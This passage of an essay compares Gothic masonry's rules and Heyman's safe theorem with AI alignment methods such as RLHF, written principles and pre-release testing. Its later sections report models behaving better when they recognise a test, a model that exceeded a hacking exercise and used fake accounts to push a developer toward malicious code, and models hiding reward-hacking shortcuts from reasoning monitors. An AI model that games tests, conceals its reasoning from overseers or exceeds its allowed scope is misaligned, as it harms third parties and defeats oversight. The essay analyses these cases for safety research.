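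Plastic theory can ignore a structure's actual state when the answer is the same for every possible state. The safe theorem guarantees this for folding but not for sliding, since a joint that holds when pressed together with 100 kN may slip at 60 kN. The theorem doesn't cover buckling either. The editors' note with Heyman's paper limits plastic theory to structures that give way gradually and have no buckling problems, and the slender piers of Beauvais may not have met those conditions.

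Boothby and Coronelli accept the method as a way to get a first result or to check a more detailed one. That first result will often be enough for an ordinary vault on firm ground, but a building with spreading supports, slender piers or active cracks needs a more detailed analysis.

### What did the theory give to practice?

A mason's rule could be trusted only for buildings like those that had already stood. With the theorem, an engineer can test a shape nobody has built, or an old building that fire or settlement has changed. Iannuzzo, for instance, used the method that combines forces and movements to design complicated block structures that need no scaffolding, and showed that they work as physical models.

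The theory also helps with repairs. Angelillo and Huerta Fernández credit Heyman with the first rational interpretation of the cracks and movements in masonry buildings, which lets an engineer leave harmless cracks alone. In a comment on Cambridge University Press's page for the second edition of Heyman's book, even Bagi, who found the counterexamples, calls it a fundamental reference for professionals.

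The choir of Beauvais passed Heyman's test, so the conditions matter as much as the test. Half a century of criticism has made them fairly clear:

| The test holds if | An engineer can check this by |
|---|---|
| The shape is accurate and no longer changing | Surveying the building as it is now, and measuring its cracks and leans over time |
| Each joint can pass on the forces in the drawing | Balancing the forces stone by stone |
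| The stones do not slide or shift sideways | Comparing the forces with the limit of friction, and looking closely at flat arches, stepped joints and spreading supports |
| The stones do not crush | Calculating the stress on the narrow strip in contact at each hinge |
| The piers do not buckle | Making a separate calculation that allows for creep |

Derand's construction also depends on conditions he did not list, such as a vault that is thin for its span and carries no heavy wall.

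## What does the masons' record suggest for AI alignment methods that lack a theory?

AI developers are in much the same position as Derand. Their methods usually work, but nobody can yet list the conditions those methods depend on. Researchers have argued for years about how much this matters, often comparing their field with alchemy, steam engines or space probes. The comparison with Gothic building is our own, and none of the writers discussed here makes it.

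The masons were lucky in ways they could not have known. A vault on its buttresses usually fails by losing stability, which depends on its proportions, not its size. Many of their buildings also had a wide safety margin. When a building did fail, it often cracked first, and other masters could study the one building that was lost. If similar conditions hold for AI, a good record so far gives us some reason to trust methods that nobody can explain, but it is much weaker evidence if they don't.

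### Three alignment heuristics and what they rest on

A large language model learns most of its abilities by predicting text. This doesn't determine how it will respond to requests, so developers train it further.

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model on judgments of its answers. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and developers adjust the first model until the second scores its answers highly. People are slow and expensive, so AI systems now do much of the judging. The method relies on a judge who can tell a good answer from one that only looks good.

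Developers also train models on written principles. They describe in ordinary language how the model should behave, have it criticise and rewrite its own answers using that description, and train it on the improved versions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an early form of this method in 2022 as "constitutional AI". The method works if the model reads the principles as the developers meant them and the behaviour carries over to situations the text never mentions.

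Before releasing a model, developers give it tasks that might lead it to cheat or cause harm, read the reasoning it writes before it acts, and use other AI systems to search the test records for problems. Developers who rely on these tests assume that the model will behave the same way in use.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses such evidence to argue that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that runs through all their behaviour and that nobody has noticed. Misalignment is a tendency to act against what developers and users intend. The report bases its claim on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, experiments with training deliberately designed to be adversarial, a review of how the company trained its current models, and the results of its tests.

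Anthropic's appeal to earlier models resembles the master mason's argument that a church like this one has stood. Anthropic rates hidden misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each ground alone, but the four grounds can add up to "very unlikely" if they are fairly independent. Suppose each would cut the odds of hidden misalignment to a third of what they were. Four independent grounds would cut the odds to 1/81, but four that all relied on the same kind of test might cut them to only slightly below a third. Anthropic's good experience with earlier models comes partly from testing those models, so the grounds overlap to some extent.

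### Building first and explaining later

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, an AI researcher, told a large machine-learning conference that the field had become a kind of alchemy. Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, called this insulting and wrong. He answered that inventions have nearly always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He thought this was because theorists prefer simple problems and take up a complicated one only when it becomes useful. According to Synced (2017), he also blamed attitudes like Rahimi's for the neglect of neural networks in the 1980s.

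The history supports LeCun's view and suggests that a rule nobody can explain may still be a good one. Quanta Magazine (2021) describes how the laws of thermodynamics emerged from a long and confusing period of work on steam engines. Gothic building is a more extreme case, since its rules had no good explanation for seven or eight centuries.

But LeCun's list contains only inventions that worked, just as a tour of French cathedrals includes only those still standing. Alchemists also had centuries of practice before a theory arrived, and the theory showed that their furnaces would never turn lead into gold. Practice can also fail in ways that earlier practice could not have revealed. The first commercial steam engines pumped water and needed no brakes. In 1769 the French engineer Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot put a steam engine on wheels without adding brakes, and he reportedly drove it into a wall.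 Masons who put a heavy tower on piers designed for a vault made a similar mistake.

LeCun repeated his defence in 2023, and VentureBeat asked for a response from Thomas Krendl Gilbert, a machine ethicist who had called AI alchemy. Gilbert replied that engineers used to build on natural science. They can design a dam for a stream or a river, he said, because theory captures the basic dynamics and the size of the dam does not matter. He thinks large language models are too big for anyone to study this way.

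The masons built very well without any such science, which contradicts his history. He is also not quite right about dams, since the stress at the foot of a stone dam grows with its height. But he picked the right issue. Masons could enlarge a building safely because its stability depends on its shape, and we know this only because somebody worked out the theory.

There is little theory of that kind for AI. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Timothy Nguyen lists some dependable regularities, such as that more computing power tends to improve performance. He notes that most of them hold only in closely related settings, unlike gravity, which governs both a falling stone and the Moon. He also points out that a neural network is software, so its mathematics is completely known, but prediction is limited because people can't make sense of it. Heyman, by contrast, understood very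 well how an arch works but could not find out how far the piers of a particular church had settled.

In *Response to Yann LeCun*, which is quoted less often than his original charge, Rahimi wrote that the problem was not really a lack of theory and that mathematics for its own sake would not help. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would let people share what they had learned. The history of masonry supports him, since Danyzy's simple experiments did more to explain how arches fall than La Hire's mathematical theory had.

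Work of this kind has begun in AI. In December 2026, researchers from Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which introduces a framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait of a model more common. They tested the framework on several models and training set-ups. If it holds up, developers could remove the cause of a bad trait, where they now often train against the symptom. The framework deals with how traits spread during training, though, not with how a much more capable system would behave.

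### How much can developers learn from small failures?

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, expects researchers to learn a great deal about alignment by trial and error, much as in ordinary research and development. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risks of AI, has pointed out that people can still learn from every failure short of catastrophe. It is also plausible that AI systems will try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers a chance to study the problem.

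Galileo's mistake offers some support for this view. His general law about strength was true, but it led him to condemn rules that worked. They worked because masonry usually failed for reasons other than lack of strength. Somebody who argues that methods developed on weak AI systems must fail on strong ones could go wrong in the same way. More capable systems certainly differ from less capable ones, but that person would also need to show that the difference affects what makes a particular method work.

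Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, tried to supply that step in 2026. His examples come from projects where nobody can try again. In 1982 engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its battery, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so no later correction could reach the lander. NASA lost the Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was a slow leak of fuel vapour during eleven months without gravity, which tests on Earth had not reproduced.

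Yudkowsky argues that experiments on today's models cannot teach us enough, though he does not deny that they teach us something. Any method for surviving an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone has to come from experiments on systems too weak to do so, and the two situations differ partly because one is safe. Lending somebody ten dollars tells you little about whether to trust them with a billion, because the temptation is different. He suggests calling this the problem of irretrievability.

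The masons' record provides almost no evidence about irreversible failures, because the masons never had one. When the vaults fell at Beauvais, the clergy had them rebuilt, and every other master in France could keep building and learn from the collapse. A trade can rely on rules with unknown limits if it can always try again after a failure.

John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, is more worried about failures that nobody notices. In most fields people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) looks at how this loop can break. Wentworth imagines a manager who pays programmers to reduce the error messages on his dashboard. The programmers soon write software that fails silently. He thinks RLHF has the same effect, because it rewards a model for whatever looks good to the judge. It may fix some problems, but it makes the rest harder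 to see.

Another of Wentworth's examples is leaded petrol, which worked perfectly in short tests but did its harm over decades, much as creep may have weakened the piers of Beauvais. He also points out that people who can't judge a problem usually can't tell good experts from bad ones. The administrators at Milan were in this position when they put their experts' dispute to a vote.

Some researchers conclude from such cases that nobody can extrapolate without a theory. They argue that an experiment describes only the system tested, and that we need a theory to know which of its features carry over to another system. At Beauvais, for example, it took a theory of buckling to show how much weaker the piers were than those of Amiens. But people often extrapolate without a theory, as when a cook makes a decent sandwich from ingredients she has never combined before. The disagreement is about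 how far people can extrapolate this way. Experience is a good guide to similar cases, but nobody knows how different a superhuman system would be from today's models.

### Is a theory of untested systems any safer?

A theory of systems that do not exist yet is also uncertain, because there is nothing to check its assumptions against. An engineer who had never heard of resonance, the build-up of vibration that can shake a bridge to pieces, might well leave it out of her model and prove that a dangerous bridge was safe.

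A good proof can cover dangers its author has not thought of, which is one of the best arguments for theory. Resonance appears in the simplest equations of vibration, and a proof that the bridge was safe against every force below a certain size, whatever its frequency, would cover resonance too. Heyman's theorem also covers every possible way an arch can fold, including those that nobody has drawn. But it covers only folding, and a slender pier can also buckle.

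Masonry theories became trustworthy because people repeatedly checked them against buildings. Old bridges that stayed up cast doubt on the middle-third rule, and even the limits of Heyman's theorem became clear only after Bagi's counterexamples. Nobody can correct a theory of superhuman AI in this way before such a system exists. So for the most dangerous systems, having a theory is less of an advantage over having only heuristics than it first appears.

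That suggests taking shorter steps, whichever approach developers prefer. They could release systems only slightly more capable than the last ones, watch them for longer and keep the ability to withdraw them. To some extent, developers can choose whether trial and error works, although Wentworth writes as though they can't. Competition between companies makes it hard to go slowly, however.

The choir at Beauvais differed from Amiens in several proportions at once, but smaller changes would not necessarily have saved it. Small changes are a good protection only for people who can see how close they are to the limit. A buttress slightly deeper than the minimum looks exactly like one with a wide safety margin, so a master who trimmed each new buttress a little could go on succeeding until one fell.

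### Does the same thing govern failure as models grow?

In masonry, stability is the main concern until spans become very large, when strength becomes the main concern. We can ask whether the main concern for alignment heuristics also changes with scale by examining the things they rely on one at a time.

| What the method relies on | Likely effect of more capable models |
|---|---|
| A judge can tell good answers from ones that only look good | Weaker, unless the judges improve as fast |
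| The model reads written principles as their authors meant them | Stronger, though a model can understand a rule without following it |
| Behaviour in tests matches behaviour in use | Weaker, because a more capable model can more easily recognise a test |
| People can stop the model or undo the damage | Weaker |

Human judgment is a bit like the strength of stone. It stays roughly the same while the load on it grows, as models write longer programs and more difficult proofs. Using AI systems as judges may raise the limit, but then someone has to check their judgments. Engineers can calculate the span at which a stone arch becomes too heavy for its material, but there is no such calculation for how capable a model must be before human approval stops being a safe guide.

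Measurements of misbehaviour do not show a simple trend either. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If misbehaviour grew with capability, the newest models would be among the worst. The lower rate could come from better training, though, so this finding does not isolate the effect of capability.

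A few months earlier, a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had a worse result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, gave the model a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had switched on internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. That is 21 per cent, but with so few runs the true rate could easily be anywhere from 11 to 35 per cent. In one run, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

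XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models behaved better, but disagree about why. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have been more aware that they were being tested.

A small calculation shows why this is so hard to settle. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. Then

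observed rate of misbehaviour = true rate × (1 − share of tests it recognises).

An older model that misbehaves 20 per cent of the time and never recognises a test will misbehave in 20 per cent of tests. A newer model with the same tendency that recognises three tests in four, and behaves well in those, will misbehave in only 5 per cent. A model that had really improved could produce the same result. To tell the two apart, testers need other evidence, such as tests that closely resemble real work or a way to read the model's internal workings.

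A mason's arch carries its load the same way whether or not anyone inspects it, but an AI model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic lists this awareness of testing among the limitations of its own risk assessment, along with the possibility that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

### How wide is the margin?

Many Gothic buildings turned out to have a comfortable margin of safety, although their builders could not measure it. Engineers can now calculate this margin for an arch, as its geometrical factor of safety. No such number exists for an AI system, so the best available evidence is the opinion of people who have studied the risk closely.

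METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did a fairly light review of Anthropic's assessment of the risk from misaligned models in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, much as an engineer might have to judge a vault from its owner's drawings. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

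Anthropic's own case rests partly on its models' limits. Its first claim is that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would help them act unnoticed. In the same way, a building may stand because its vault is light, even if nobody has shown that the buttresses are deep enough. That margin of safety is real, but other things being equal, it will shrink as the models improve, whereas a margin that came from alignment might not. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from very low to low.

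Developers try to set limits in advance. Anthropic has a threshold for when AI systems speed up AI research enough to call for stronger precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The company and its reviewers were assessing the same models, and neither could be sure whether they had crossed it. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for automated research in the August report. Such a threshold is partly a decision, unlike the limit thickness of an arch, which is a physical property.

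Statistics can provide a more modest margin. If a model goes through 3,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 tasks. A model that handles a million tasks a day could still fail up to a thousand times daily. That may be acceptable for small failures, but not if a single failure could be disastrous. The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. The masons' evidence had this weakness, since the churches they copied were a fair sample of ordinary vaults on good ground but a poor guide to crossing towers.

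### Do failures show early, and can people survive them?

So far AI failures have been small enough to learn from. During 2026 Anthropic found that its models had broken into the systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had begun to change its practices within a month of disclosing the first incidents.

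It took a while to find all the incidents, however. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 records that found three. That search had missed a set of records, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

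A monk at Ely could see that the tower was in danger by looking up, but here a failure that affected a real organisation went unnoticed for about seven months, until somebody found it by chance while preparing records for an outside reviewer. The models in these four cases had not tried to hide anything. A model that did would be much harder to catch, especially if the reviewer were a copy of a similar model.

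The most useful early sign at present is probably the reasoning that models write before they act. A model that plans to cheat often writes this in its reasoning, so it is tempting to penalise such thoughts during training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures on the effects of doing this, from a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

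During that run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

If the signs of cheating are a fair count of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model mentioned roughly 89 and left out 11. By the end there were about 126, of which it mentioned 80 and left out 46, so the number left out had roughly quadrupled. Google also examined a comparable run in which the training process could no longer see the reasoning, and there the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to leave more of them out.

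This is close to what Wentworth predicted in 2022. Anyone who watched only the reasoning would have seen a 61 per cent improvement while the behaviour got worse. The result also gives Christiano's side some support, because trial and error led Google's researchers to notice the effect, measure it against a comparison run and publish it. They could do so because they had a second way to detect shortcuts, by looking at the solutions, but there may be no second way for tasks whose results people cannot check.

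These figures are a good reason for developers not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Similarly, a builder checking whether a wall is still moving would leave a crack open and measure it from time to time, because plaster would hide the movement without stopping it. One drawback is that the reasoning will sometimes contain things a company would prefer its model not to write. The policy also protects only one kind of evidence, and a model can still learn to leave things out of its reasoning in other ways, for instance by training on text about how people monitor AI systems.

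Even perfect early signs would help only if small failures and large ones had the same cause. The break-ins of 2026 were a fair warning about reckless pursuit of a task, which developers can train against, but not about a system that behaves well until it can do serious damage. At Beauvais, there was plenty of warning before the tower fell in 1573, but no record survives of any before the choir collapsed in 1284.
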